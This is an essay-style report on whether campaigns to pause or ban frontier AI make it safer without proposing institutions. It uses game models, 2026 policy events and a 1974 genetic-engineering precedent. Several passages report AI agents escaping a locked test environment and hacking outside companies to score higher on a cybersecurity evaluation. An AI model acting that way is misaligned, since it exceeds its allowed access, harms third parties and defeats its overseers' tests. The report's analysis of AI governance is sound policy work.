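# Does opposing frontier AI without proposing institutions make it safer?

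## What it means to oppose frontier AI without naming an institution

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the training runs that produce them. A few companies build these systems, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and since 2023 a growing number of people have asked them to stop. Some of the demands include a draft law or a proposed agency. Many are only a few words long, such as "pause AI", "do not build it" or "ban superintelligence" (AI that would greatly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks). This report uses "unspecified opposition" for these short demands, which leave open who decides, who checks, who enforces and when the restriction ends. They name no institution, meaning a standing body or binding rule with the power to decide, verify or enforce, such as an agency, a treaty or a licensing regime.

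A campaign against frontier AI that names no institution improves safety if it makes serious harm from AI less likely, or smaller, than it would have been had nobody campaigned.

Until recently this mattered mostly to outsiders. In the summer of 2026 Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that co-founders and chief scientists at the laboratories had taken up a cause of sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres. That July, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI down, which do not yet exist. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. On 30 November *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026),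 set out five principles for a law but called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Hours later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Casar replied to Amodei that Congress must ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

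Very little of this binds anybody. An Axios column, which also ran as Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), summed up the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay on the subject as "no new laws, no real enforcement". That may change because, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Democratic victories in the November midterms have made safety legislation more likely. Campaigners have limited public attention, so they face a practical choice between drafting the law and getting more people to want one.

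### Training, release and use

Training is the computation that produces a model. Release is the decision to let people outside the company have it. Use is anything anyone does with the model, including what its developer does in-house before a release or without one.

Most campaigns against frontier AI target training, though they are often called "anti-deployment", a word that blurs release and use. Campaigners use the verbs "pause", "build" and "develop", as in the title of Sharpe's (2025) essay *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches the smartest humans in every domain). By contrast, the moratoria on facial recognition that activists sought around 2020 mostly targeted use.

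A restriction at one of these points leaves the others open. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, apparently to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. No customer was involved, so a ban on release alone would not have prevented it. Another worry is that AI systems will soon build their own successors, which would be a use of AI inside the laboratory. For this reason, The Business Times reports, Amodei wants Congress to bar developers for 60 to 90 days from using their latest models to train the next ones.

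The choice of target also affects verification, meaning how outsiders can check that a developer or country is keeping to a limit. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes hard caps on the computation used to train and run models. He thinks governments could enforce these caps because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. This is plausible for a large training run, but measuring computation would not show whether a laboratory was using its model to write marketing copy or to design the next one.

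The Sanders–Casar bill covers all three points. It would prohibit developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing superintelligence, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide, 2026). It would also pause development of advanced systems short of superintelligence until new rules exist, then require federal approval before deployment, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, Associated Press, 2026).

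### Five questions to put to a demand

How much does a demand specify? Five questions bring it out.

1. What does it forbid?
2. Who decides whether a given system or training run falls under it?
3. How do outsiders check that developers comply?
4. What happens to violators?
5. When does the restriction end?

The answer to the last is the exit condition, the stated test that somebody must meet before a pause or ban lifts.

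Three invented demands show that specification comes in degrees.

- "Stop the race to superintelligence." This answers only the question of what to forbid, and loosely, since two engineers could disagree about whether their next model counts.
- "Congress must halt every training run larger than today's largest until scientists agree that it is safe." Here there is a line, a decider and a hazy exit condition, with no inspector and no penalty.
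- "A federal agency shall license every training run above 10^26 operations, inspect the data centres, fine unlicensed developers a tenth of their revenue, and close after five years unless Congress renews it." All five questions have an answer.

The licensing demand may be complete and still be a bad idea. Its threshold could be too high or too low, and a rich company might treat the fine as a cost of business.

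Real proposals have similar gaps, including those from people who know the technology best. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, asked developers to commit to common limits, but he named neither the initial limit nor a starting date, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* noted. Altman and Brockman's essay proposes measuring models by perplexity, or how well they predict the next piece of text, and would tie the first threshold to whether people can still monitor the models. It does not specify where that threshold lies, who would verify it or what would follow a breach, a criticism that Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* repeats from The Next Web. According to the same article, the main difference between OpenAI and Anthropic is that OpenAI would leave the decision to an agreement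 among laboratories, while Anthropic would leave it to the law.

The Sanders–Casar bill does much better on paper. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the sponsors' own summary, describes a new cabinet-level agency that would monitor frontier systems throughout their life, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. The pause would end once the agency had rules and a review process in place, but the ban on superintelligence would be permanent. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, puts the trigger for the pause at 10^25 training operations. Regulators would still have to judge when a system's abilities had become broad enough to count as superintelligence, a difficulty that TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out. The bill was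 also unlikely to pass in the Congress that received it.

### The two positions

One side holds that opposition improves safety only when it comes with an institutional proposal. A developer that stops alone falls behind those that continue. So a demand that persuades only the most conscientious company, or the most responsive country, causes leakage, where the work moves elsewhere instead of stopping. To prevent this, each party needs reason to believe that the others have stopped too. That takes inspection, penalties and an authority over all of them, none of which opposition alone supplies.

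Carl Shulman, a longtime writer on AI risk, argues in the comments under Sharpe's essay that a US slowdown without a lasting agreement can be worse than doing nothing, because it shrinks the country's lead over China. A closer race leaves less room for safety work and for a pause later, when the systems are more dangerous. He would have campaigners ask for an agreement between states, which would then regulate their own companies. He also warns against intermediate goals that would do great damage if the global deal fails and make the deal only slightly more likely. Shulman objects to a unilateral pause rather than to vagueness, but the two are connected because a demand that doesn't say who must stop will bind only those who happen to listen.

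Another commenter, Larks, doubted that the mechanism was so certain. The country that carried on might gain so large a lead that it had more slack than anyone before. It might feel less hurry and pause as well. Or it might slow down because it had relied on copying the leader's models and smuggling in the leader's chips. Shulman thought the first two unlikely. He saw some truth in the point about copying, but still expected the gap to close, with most of the slowing coming early, when it helps least. Neither had data, and they disagreed about how large these effects would be.

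The other side holds that opposition can first change what people find acceptable and leave the design of institutions for later. On this view, legislatures seldom restrict an activity that voters regard as inevitable, so somebody has to persuade voters that stopping is possible before anybody will draft a restriction. Holly Elmore, a founder of the protest group PauseAI and executive director of PauseAI US, argues this in the same thread. She considers "Pause NOW" the clearest message and thinks arguments about implementation can wait, because "What's realistic is to some extent what the public says is realistic."

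The best support for her view may come from Aguirre, who has already designed computation caps, strict liability and tiers of regulation, but writes that the missing ingredient is "political and social will". If he is right, another design would add little. Detailed proposals are also easier to attack. When Amodei published his principles, David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called them "regulatory capture", a set of fixed costs that big laboratories can absorb and small ones cannot. That objection would be hard to raise against the words "pause AI".

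Matthew Barnett, also replying to Sharpe, denies that the laboratories face a coordination problem. He argues that extinction would kill their engineers and investors along with everyone else, so each company already weighs the danger, and they differ in how large they think it is. If he is right, a campaign that changed those beliefs would change the companies' conduct without a treaty, though Barnett does not say this himself. But his premise looks doubtful. Founders share the risk of death equally with the public but keep a far larger share of the gains, so they have reason to accept more danger than the public would. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* also describe "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone.

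### "Only if", "more if" and "sooner if"

People in this dispute often conflate claims that need different evidence. Let g_u be the safety gain from a campaign that opposes frontier AI without proposing an institution, and g_s the gain from the same campaign with an institutional design.

- "Only if" means that g_u is zero or negative.
- "More if" means that g_s is greater than g_u.
- "Sooner if" means that the gain arrives earlier with a design, whatever its eventual size.

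A single solid case in which a vague demand reduced harm would disprove the general claim that opposition makes AI safer only if it proposes an institution. It would not disprove the claim that opposition reduces harm more if it proposes one. Testing that claim requires comparing campaigns that differ only in how detailed their demands are, and such pairs are rare. A detailed proposal can also bring safety sooner without bringing more of it. For example, two campaigns might end in the same treaty, one after three years and the other after ten. When the technology changes month by month, those seven years could matter more than anything in the treaty's text. But a detailed proposal could also delay the treaty if allies spend those years quarrelling over the draft.

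Even if a halt holds only when some institution enforces it, it does not follow that opposition helps only if the campaigners propose that institution. Civil servants, legislators or, as in November 2026, the companies that the rules would bind can draft the design instead. Shulman's argument gives good support to the claim that a halt needs an enforcing institution, but the claim that campaigners must propose it also requires assuming that nobody else will supply the design in time.

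### Refusal as an act in its own right

Both positions treat saying "no" as a means to safety, but some academic work on technology and ethics treats it as legitimate in itself. Barocas, Biega and colleagues (2020) convened a conference session, *When Not to Design, Build, or Deploy*, during campaigns against facial recognition and protests by technology workers under the hashtag #TechWontBuildIt. They complained that researchers kept proposing repairs to systems and seldom discussed whether anyone should build them at all.

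In *Resistance and refusal to algorithmic harms* (2022), Maya Indira Ganesh and Emanuel Moss distinguish refusal from a dominant form of resistance that "filters up" to large technology companies and comes back as design fixes. Wright (2022), in a research summary of the same title, explains that in their account of refusal, people outside the companies stop asking how an algorithm was unfair and ask why it is there at all. Refusal can be as small as keeping one's private life offline, but it requires that a person can opt out and still hold a place in society.

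On this view, refusal shifts the burden of proof. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), which favours refusing certain systems instead of reforming them, cites a critique of software that predicts individuals' futures to make decisions about them. The critique concludes that people should presume such systems illegitimate. Refusal also preserves the integrity of the person who refuses. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) responds to the familiar argument that if we do not build a system, someone else will, and perhaps a worse one. It answers that weighing the two outcomes leaves out a person's reasons for not building what she cannot endorse.

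This seems right as ethics, but it is an incomplete answer to the safety question, since an engineer can keep her integrity while a rival trains the same model a month later. Refusing to use a system also does more good when the harm comes from its use. A city that declines to buy facial recognition prevents some harm, but declining to buy a chatbot doesn't stop the underlying model from being trained. Barocas and colleagues saw this gap and raised the question of an exit condition, asking what happens after the moratoria and whether those who demand them want to reject a technology completely or only to halt it until rules exist.

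### What would count as evidence

A campaign can affect attitudes, stated policy, binding rules, developers' conduct and, finally, risk. A change at one of these levels need not produce a change at the next.

Attitudes and stated policy are the easiest to observe, and both changed a great deal in 2026, but it is hard to know why. Axios credits the shift among the laboratories to a run of alarming disclosures, including an unreleased Anthropic model that found security flaws nobody had noticed for almost two decades, and OpenAI's escaped agents. Protesters had been making their case for years by then. They may have made the laboratories more receptive, or the events alone may have caused the shift. Binding rules are also easy to observe, and there were almost none at the federal level.

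Conduct is harder to interpret than it looks. Anthropic says it has put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future models' capabilities, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, asks how anyone outside the company would know, since no outsider saw the original date or will see training begin. The blogger does believe that something in the schedule changed, because a false statement in Anthropic's share prospectus would carry legal risk. Projects abandoned without an announcement are even harder to interpret. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) identifies a gap in research on why organisations abandon AI development, particularly for systems they never deployed.

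Risk is what matters, but almost nobody observes it. A catastrophe that does not happen leaves no record of what prevented it. The worst outcomes would be rare or unique, so researchers cannot measure their frequency, and they cannot compare 2026 with a version of it in which nobody protested. They can count smaller incidents, but a fall in those may reflect better security or less reporting. Any claim that a campaign reduced risk therefore has to be inferred from changes in laboratories' conduct, and whether those changes reduce or increase risk is disputed. If Shulman is right, a laboratory that slows down alone does what campaigners asked but makes the world more dangerous.

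## When an announcement alone changes what developers do

A public demand can change a laboratory's behavior by changing what its managers expect other laboratories to do. A simple game with two developers shows when this can happen. Its numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured what a laboratory loses by racing or by stopping.

### A game with two developers

Each developer either races, building its next system as fast as it can, or holds back. Racing lowers a developer's payoff by k, which covers damage to its reputation, the loss of staff and customers, and expected penalties. One developer's payoffs are below, and the other's are the same with the roles reversed.

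| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3 | −2 |
| **Race** | 4 − k | 1 − k |

If the other developer holds back, holding back yields 3 and racing yields 4 − k, so racing is better when k is below 1. If the other developer races, holding back yields −2 and racing yields 1 − k, so racing is better when k is below 3. The best choice therefore depends on whether k is below 1, between 1 and 3, or above 3.

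- When k is below 1, racing is best whatever the other developer does. Both race and get 1 − k, though both would prefer the 3 that they could have had by holding back together. This is a prisoner's dilemma.
- When k is between 1 and 3, each developer does best by copying the other. There are two stable outcomes, one where both race and one where both hold back, because neither developer gains by leaving either of them alone.
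- When k is above 3, holding back is best whatever the other developer does.

In the middle range, the choice depends on what each developer expects the other to do. If a developer thinks the other will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 3p − 2(1 − p), or 5p − 2, and racing is worth (4 − k)p + (1 − k)(1 − p), or 3p + 1 − k. So the developer holds back if p is at least (3 − k)/2. It needs to be 75% confident that its rival will hold back if k = 1.5, but only 25% confident if k = 2.5.

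It is hard to tell which range the real laboratories are in. Axios described their position as "the classic prisoner's dilemma", because a laboratory that slows down alone risks defeat. But slowing down alone is a mistake at every k below 3, so laboratories in the middle range would have the same fear. The two ranges differ in whether a laboratory would hold back if it were certain that the others would. Executives' statements about this are weak evidence, because even a developer that intends to race gains 3 when its rival holds back, and so has a reason to praise restraint in public.

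### What opposition adds and what an institution adds

Public opposition raises k when engineers refuse to work for a company that races, or when customers leave it. It can also raise p, if each developer sees the pressure on the other and concludes that the other will give in. If k is 1.5 and a developer is 60% confident that its rival will hold back, it races, because racing is worth 1.3 to it and holding back only 1.0. A campaign could get it to hold back without proposing an institution, either by raising its confidence to 80%, which would make holding back worth 2.0 and racing 1.9, or by raising k to 2, which would make 50% confidence enough.

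An institution adds q × F to k, the cost of racing, where q is the chance of detection and F is the penalty. If opposition contributes 0.5 and nothing else does, k is 0.5 and the developers race, however much they trust each other. Adding an agency that catches one violation in ten and imposes a penalty of 2 raises k only to 0.7, so they still race. If the agency catches half of all violations, with the same penalty and the same opposition, k is 1.5 and they reach the middle range.

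Opposition still matters once this agency exists. Without opposition, k would be exactly 1, and a developer would hold back only if it were certain that its rival would too. Even with both opposition and the agency, each developer needs to be 75% confident that its rival will hold back. For holding back to be the best choice whatever the rival does, q × F would have to exceed 2.5. That requires a penalty above 5 if the agency catches half of violations, or above 25 if it catches a tenth.

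The game therefore supports only the narrow claim that weak opposition achieves nothing by itself when racing otherwise has few downsides for developers. It doesn't support the general claim that opposition works only if it comes with an institution, because if opposition were worth 1.2 instead of 0.5, the developers would be in the middle range even without an agency. An inspectorate that has only been proposed can't catch anyone, so q stays at zero until a government creates one. Proposing a design helps only if it makes a government more likely to do so.

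### Common knowledge

A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. *Elevating Common Knowledge*, by the political scientist Michael Chwe (2015), gives the example of a march that millions of people want to join, but only if a million others join too. People stay home if they expect a low turnout and march if they expect a high one, so either expectation proves correct. To get people to march, the organisers have to let each person know that the others have also heard about it. *Culture, Circles, and Commercials* (Chwe, 1998) makes the stronger claim that common knowledge is necessary for solving such problems.

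Some experimental evidence indicates that publicity matters apart from content. Chwe describes a study by Eric Arias, who tested an audio soap opera against domestic violence in a village in Oaxaca, Mexico. People who listened to it at home on a CD player did not significantly change their attitudes. It did have an effect when it was played over the village loudspeaker or at a community meeting, so that listeners knew their neighbours had heard it too. By the same reasoning, an open letter may do more than the same letter sent privately to each laboratory, but it could do so only in the middle range. Below k = 1, a developer would race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back.

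The end of footbinding in China, another of Chwe's cases, is a closer parallel to an AI pause. Families bound their daughters' feet because other families did, and a daughter with unbound feet would have struggled to marry. Reformers founded societies whose members publicly pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. A practice that had lasted a thousand years collapsed in a generation. The societies seem not to have needed a state inspectorate, but their pledge specified what members would do. It also removed the penalty for complying, since a daughter with natural feet could now marry another member's son. Families arranging a marriage could find out whether a bride's feet were bound. An unspecified demand to "pause AI" has none of these features. Outsiders cannot see a training run, and a laboratory that stops gets nothing in return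 from the others.

Common knowledge can also work against a campaign. If a thousand prominent people ask for a pause and every laboratory carries on, each learns that the others ignored the request, and p may fall. A law can raise p even before anyone is caught breaking it. Chwe cites the legal scholar Richard McAdams, who argues that people obey laws largely because other people do.

### A fuller model with the same three ranges

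Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find the same three ranges in a much richer model, which suggests that the ranges don't arise only because the two-developer game is so simple, with one move and four numbers. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from zero to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or the preparedness of institutions, advances at a fixed rate g. Whenever the more capable firm is past the threshold, a disaster could end both firms' profits, and in most versions of the model the risk grows with how far past the threshold the firm is.

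Which behaviour is stable depends on the "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would make perpetual racing as costly as it is in the model. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable but racing at every opportunity is not. Between these limits, both are stable. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1.

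Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with a hazard of 0.9, where one firm has a small lead. The leader could slow to the pace of safety research and let its rival catch up. If the rival then slows down too, both firms stay safe for good. If the rival keeps racing, the leader gains only a short safe interval and loses its lead. Slowing down is worth 0.3396 per unit of the leader's initial profit and racing at once is worth 0.3448, so the leader races for a gain of about 1.5%. With a gap this small, a modest change in what the leader expects of its rival, or modest damage to its reputation from racing, could change its choice.

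The model does not include public opposition, though. Firms move between ranges when the danger to their own profits changes, when safety research speeds up, or when they become more patient. So the model supports the three-range structure but does not show that a campaign can move firms between ranges.

It also shows why a sincere announcement may not be enough. If internal progress stays hidden for a time L, a firm that secretly races can build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival responds. In a version of the middle range where the risk has a ceiling, pacing survives only if L is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators, outsiders who track a company's unreleased models from within, could shorten this delay. The evaluators don't need the power to fine anyone, because the rival's return to racing is the punishment. A demand may therefore still work without specifying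 penalties, but it is less likely to work without specifying how compliance will be verified.

### Leakage to third parties

Both models have only two developers, fewer than the real world has. In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good, ran a series of essays on whether to push for a pause. The announcement, *Debate series: should we push for a pause on the development of AI?*, called that year's open letter unlikely to succeed but credited it with drawing attention to slowing AI. One essay, *AI pause will likely backfire*, raised several objections that have dominated the dispute since.

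The essay predicts leakage, because any realistic pause would cover only some Western countries. The least cautious researchers would then join laboratories elsewhere, perhaps remotely. Illegal laboratories inside the pausing countries would rent hardware abroad. Other governments would promote their own research to get ahead while they could.

The game extends to more developers if holding back is worthwhile only when everyone does it. At k = 1.5, a developer then needs to be at least 75% confident that all the others will hold back. If it is 90% confident in each, independently, it will hold back alongside two others (81%) but not three (73%). At k = 2.5, it would hold back alongside as many as thirteen. Leakage therefore does the most damage when the penalty for racing is barely high enough to matter. A developer that the campaign cannot reach at all does more damage still, because its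 k stays low and it is certain to race.

The usual reply is that campaigners want an international pause, not a pause in one country. *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, complains that opponents keep attacking a unilateral pause that almost nobody supports. It quotes PauseAI, which is "primarily asking for an international pause, enforced by a treaty" that China would also have to sign. It also quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants enough major powers to say they are willing to stop that no country loses by agreeing.

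This is a convincing description of what campaigners want, but it concedes a lot as a defence of unspecified opposition, because a treaty is an institution. Yudkowsky's version concedes less, because a government that says "we will stop if you will" has raised p without building anything. The 2023 essay anticipated part of this reply by distinguishing the ideal policy from the one that governments would adopt under pressure, since a campaign may ask for a treaty and get a national law.

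States might also have selfish reasons to join. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that either pause or race toward superintelligence, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the states think catastrophe would be bad enough relative to the benefit of winning, a mutual pause becomes stable, and if they think it would be worse still, a mutual pause is the only stable outcome. Because states act on the danger they perceive, opposition could help by changing that perception. The preprint cites Western polls and the open letters of 2023 and 2025 as signs that perceived danger is rising. The Future of Life Institute, to which two of the preprint's authors belong, published those letters. But signatures and polls are weak evidence of what a government believes, especially the one in Beijing.

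Even states willing to slow down would need to check on each other. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* notes that each would have to slow down without being able to verify that its rival had done so. It adds that inspectors can visit a uranium plant, whereas the data, algorithms, talent and computing power behind AI are scattered around the world. *AI breakout time a mechanism for an enforceable AI pause*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes setting the limit so far short of dangerous capabilities that inspectors would catch a violator before it reached them. The proposal is modelled on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which collapsed. The post blames the collapse on politics largely unrelated to the mechanism. This may be true, but a pause treaty would face politics too. The proposal also depends on where the limit is set,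 which a demand without details leaves out.

However, precise limits cause their own leakage. The 2023 essay predicted that laboratories operating legally would exploit the definition of a "frontier" model, for example by building systems with fewer parameters than the limit and using them more efficiently. A vague norm against racing might be harder to evade this way, but it might also be easier to ignore.

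### When the cautious stop first

The two developers in the game have the same k, but real companies differ. A laboratory that recruited its staff by promising safety has more to lose from a campaign than one whose staff never cared about it. Suppose a campaign raises k to 3.2 for the careful laboratory and to 0.5 for the careless one. The careful laboratory holds back, the careless one races, and their payoffs are −2 and 3.5. If the careless laboratory then builds the most capable system with fewer precautions, the campaign has made the world more dangerous. This is the most plausible way for unspecified opposition to reduce safety, and it doesn't require a foreign rival.

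Roussel and colleagues find a similar outcome among states, which they call "Subversion". The leader pauses because it fears catastrophe, and the state behind it uses the pause to overtake. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that being behind leads players to make less safe choices. In its game the unsafe choice always earns more in the current round: 2.4 instead of 1 against a safe rival, and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. Over the whole race, two players who always choose safety expect 59 each, and two who never do expect 68 each multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster. Mutual safety therefore has the higher expected payoff once the maximum risk of disaster exceeds about 13%, but in every round a player can still earn more by choosing the unsafe option. It is hard to say how far such a stylised game predicts the behaviour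 of a company with a board and lawyers.

The first of two replies is that a leader may be able to stop without losing. *Pause For Thought*, the same blog's overview of the 2023 debate, describes a "surgical pause" in which the leading laboratory uses its lead for safety work and, in theory, needs nobody's cooperation. In the game, this would raise the payoff from holding back alone. If a comfortable lead raised it from −2 to 0, then once k reached 1 the leader would hold back whatever its rival did. But a lead runs out, and Shulman's worry about a closer race later applies here too.

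Fudenberg and Koh provide the other reply. Their stable slowdown includes a period in which the follower races while the leader waits, so a follower that speeds up during the leader's pause may be on the way to a joint pause. That depends on whether it stops once it has caught up, which observers cannot know in advance.

### Stockpiled chips

*AI pause will likely backfire* also gives an early statement of the overhang objection, which is that computing power accumulates during a pause in training, so progress jumps when the pause ends. The essay notes that computation per dollar doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. If this continued through a pause that did not cover hardware, AI systems would be at least 16 times faster after ten years and 256 times faster after twenty. If the pause ended suddenly, these gains would arrive all at once. Researchers would then have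 little time to notice and correct failures in the new systems, which the author regards as the source of almost all catastrophic risk from AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend.

The arithmetic is correct, but at the same rate a six-month pause would produce a gain of only about 15%, so the objection applies to long pauses that end abruptly. The author accepts that a gradual exit would shrink the jump, but doubts that politicians would manage one. The calculation also assumes that chipmakers carry on as before. If governments banned the largest training runs, companies would have less reason to buy chips, although they would still want them for running existing models.

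Three years later the matter was still unsettled among people who favour slowing down. *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists among its open questions whether stockpiling during a slowdown would create an overhang, whether that would be dangerous and whether a plan should restrict chips too. Protesters can call for a pause without answering these questions about scope and exit conditions, but whoever ends the pause has to answer them.

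The same essay also makes a more fundamental objection than the one about chips. It argues that safety researchers learn mainly by testing ideas on capable models, and that a pause would restrict them to models that were already fairly well behaved. If so, holding back together is worth less than 3, and the game makes every campaign for a pause look better than it is. The events of 2026 give this view some support, since nobody could have studied agents that break out of a test environment on a system too weak to do it. Those events also show the harm that can come from learning this way. The objection is strongest against a permanent halt and weaker against a slowdown that lets researchers finish studying one generation before companies train the next.

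### Opposition that falls on everyone equally

In the game, k lowers a developer's payoff only when that developer races. Much real hostility to AI companies is less selective. If the public dislikes a developer that paused as much as one that didn't, opposition lowers all four payoffs by the same amount and changes neither developer's choice. To raise k, people have to treat developers that race worse than those that pause, so they need to be able to tell which are which.

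If a demand to stop racing doesn't define racing, a laboratory can reply that it is pacing itself, and customers and job applicants cannot check. Even a demand that relies only on reputational pressure may therefore need some detail about what it forbids. A simple rule such as "No training run larger than the last one" would be enough, provided that outsiders could learn the sizes of the runs.

Opposition that treats every AI developer alike can still work in other ways. It can slow the whole industry by denying it money, staff or places to build, without changing anyone's incentive to race. Voters who dislike every AI company may also elect legislators who then write rules that distinguish between them. And pressure that reaches every developer is less likely to stop only the cautious ones. Equal treatment is useful when it penalizes any developer that races, including those whose staff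 and customers do not care.

### Detail and the size of the coalition

Each detail added to a demand may improve compliance but lose supporters. Suppose the slogan "stop racing" produces opposition of 1.2, so a developer holds back if it is at least 90% confident that its rival will too. The organisers then add a licensing agency to their demand, and half of their supporters leave because they distrust agencies or wanted a total ban. If the legislature creates the agency, with a penalty of 2 and a 50% chance of detection, k becomes 0.6 + 1 = 1.6, and 70% confidence is enough. If the legislature refuses, k is only 0.6 and both developers race. The detailed campaign therefore works better than the slogan if its law passes and worse if it fails, and losing supporters makes failure more likely.

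The 2023 debate suggests that such losses are real. Its participants all thought AI was dangerous but disagreed about what "pause" meant. *Pause For Thought* contrasts a surgical pause by a leading laboratory with a regulatory pause, for which David Manheim proposed an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration. Supporters of the two could campaign together for a pause while wanting different laws.

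The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this sort of cooperation an "incompletely theorized agreement", meaning one between people who do not agree all the way from general theory to particular result. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, Sunstein (1994) separates agreements that lack a shared reason from agreements that lack shared content. People may want to protect an endangered species for the sake of nature, ecological stability or future medicines, but they agree on what to protect. Sunstein calls the second kind of agreement "incompletely specified". People who favour racial equality, for example, may share a principle and still disagree about affirmative action.

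Supporters of "Ban superintelligence" often have different reasons, which matters little, and different ideas of what the ban would cover, which matters more. Sunstein's work gives some support to agreeing on a demand before settling its details. He observes that legislators have often managed to create large regulatory agencies only by agreeing on words such as "feasible" or "a margin of safety" and leaving others to specify them. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, likewise considers agreement on abstract formulations crucial to making constitutions. But those legislators left the details to an agency with staff and legal powers, while a petition gives no one in particular the job of settling them.

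Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, is mainly interested in agreement on particulars, and there he advises against vagueness. He says that when lawyers disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, apply the idea to AI policy. They want people worried about present harms and people worried about future catastrophe to back the same policies for different reasons. One of their precedents is the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missiles in the 1950s and 1960s. Like today's campaigners, these scientists opposed a technology, but they continued to agree broadly on concrete policy goals and helped prepare the 1972 treaty that limited the missiles.

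How many supporters a coalition loses by making its demand more detailed depends on the kind of detail. If it adds an official reason, such as the risk of extinction, it loses supporters who have other reasons and does not make developers any more likely to comply. Adding an inspector may lose fewer supporters and improve compliance more, because someone worried about jobs and someone worried about extinction can both want to know what is happening in a data centre. Adding a numerical limit on the size of a training run probably falls somewhere in between.

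Stix and Maas warn that a badly drafted agreement may settle on principles too broad to act on, which they call the worst of both worlds. They also think such agreements can be brittle, because nobody knows in advance which question will break them. If a campaign hasn't specified its demand, a likely time for it to split is when a government makes an offer. If Congress proposed a 60-day pause, some of those who had signed "pause AI" would declare victory and others would denounce the offer, just when the campaign most needed to agree.

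## Two moratoria on genetic engineering, 1974 and 1998

Genetic engineering has had two moratoria, both of which ended long enough ago to judge. In July 1974 eleven American biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments and named the bodies that should decide how to restart them. In the late 1990s European protesters opposed genetically modified (GM) crops, mostly without proposing institutions to govern them, and the European Union approved no new GM crops between late 1998 and 2004. Both halts held, and the European one suggests that opposition can stop something without an institutional proposal.

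### From a telephone call to a moratorium

Recombinant DNA combines genes from different organisms. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Talbot, 1983) explains that researchers use an enzyme to cut open a plasmid, a small loop of bacterial DNA, and let it take up a piece of DNA from another species. They put the plasmid back into a bacterium, which copies the foreign piece each time it divides. Researchers usually used *E. coli*, and because some strains live in the human gut, biologists worried that a dangerous combination might spread.

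The first objection did not include a proposal for an institution. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. According to Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg that June to object. Berg consulted other colleagues and by the autumn had decided to postpone that part of the work. The objection stopped only Berg's laboratory. By 1974, according to Time's *Doomsday*, some of the scientists requesting plasmids were planning the same kind of experiment.

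The next appeal named an institution but didn't ask for a halt. Participants at a conference in June 1973 heard that a new enzyme could join DNA from almost any source, and voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards and recommend guidelines. The work continued, and within a year researchers had put toad DNA into *E. coli*.

The Academy gave the job to Berg, who called a one-day meeting at MIT in April 1974. Berg later recalled one participant, Norton Zinder, saying that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do the experiments. They did so in a letter that July. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), they asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

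- making new plasmids that could give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to produce toxins, that they did not already have;
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or to other viral DNA.

They also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to consider setting up an advisory committee to assess the hazards and write guidelines, and they asked for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that their concern was based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

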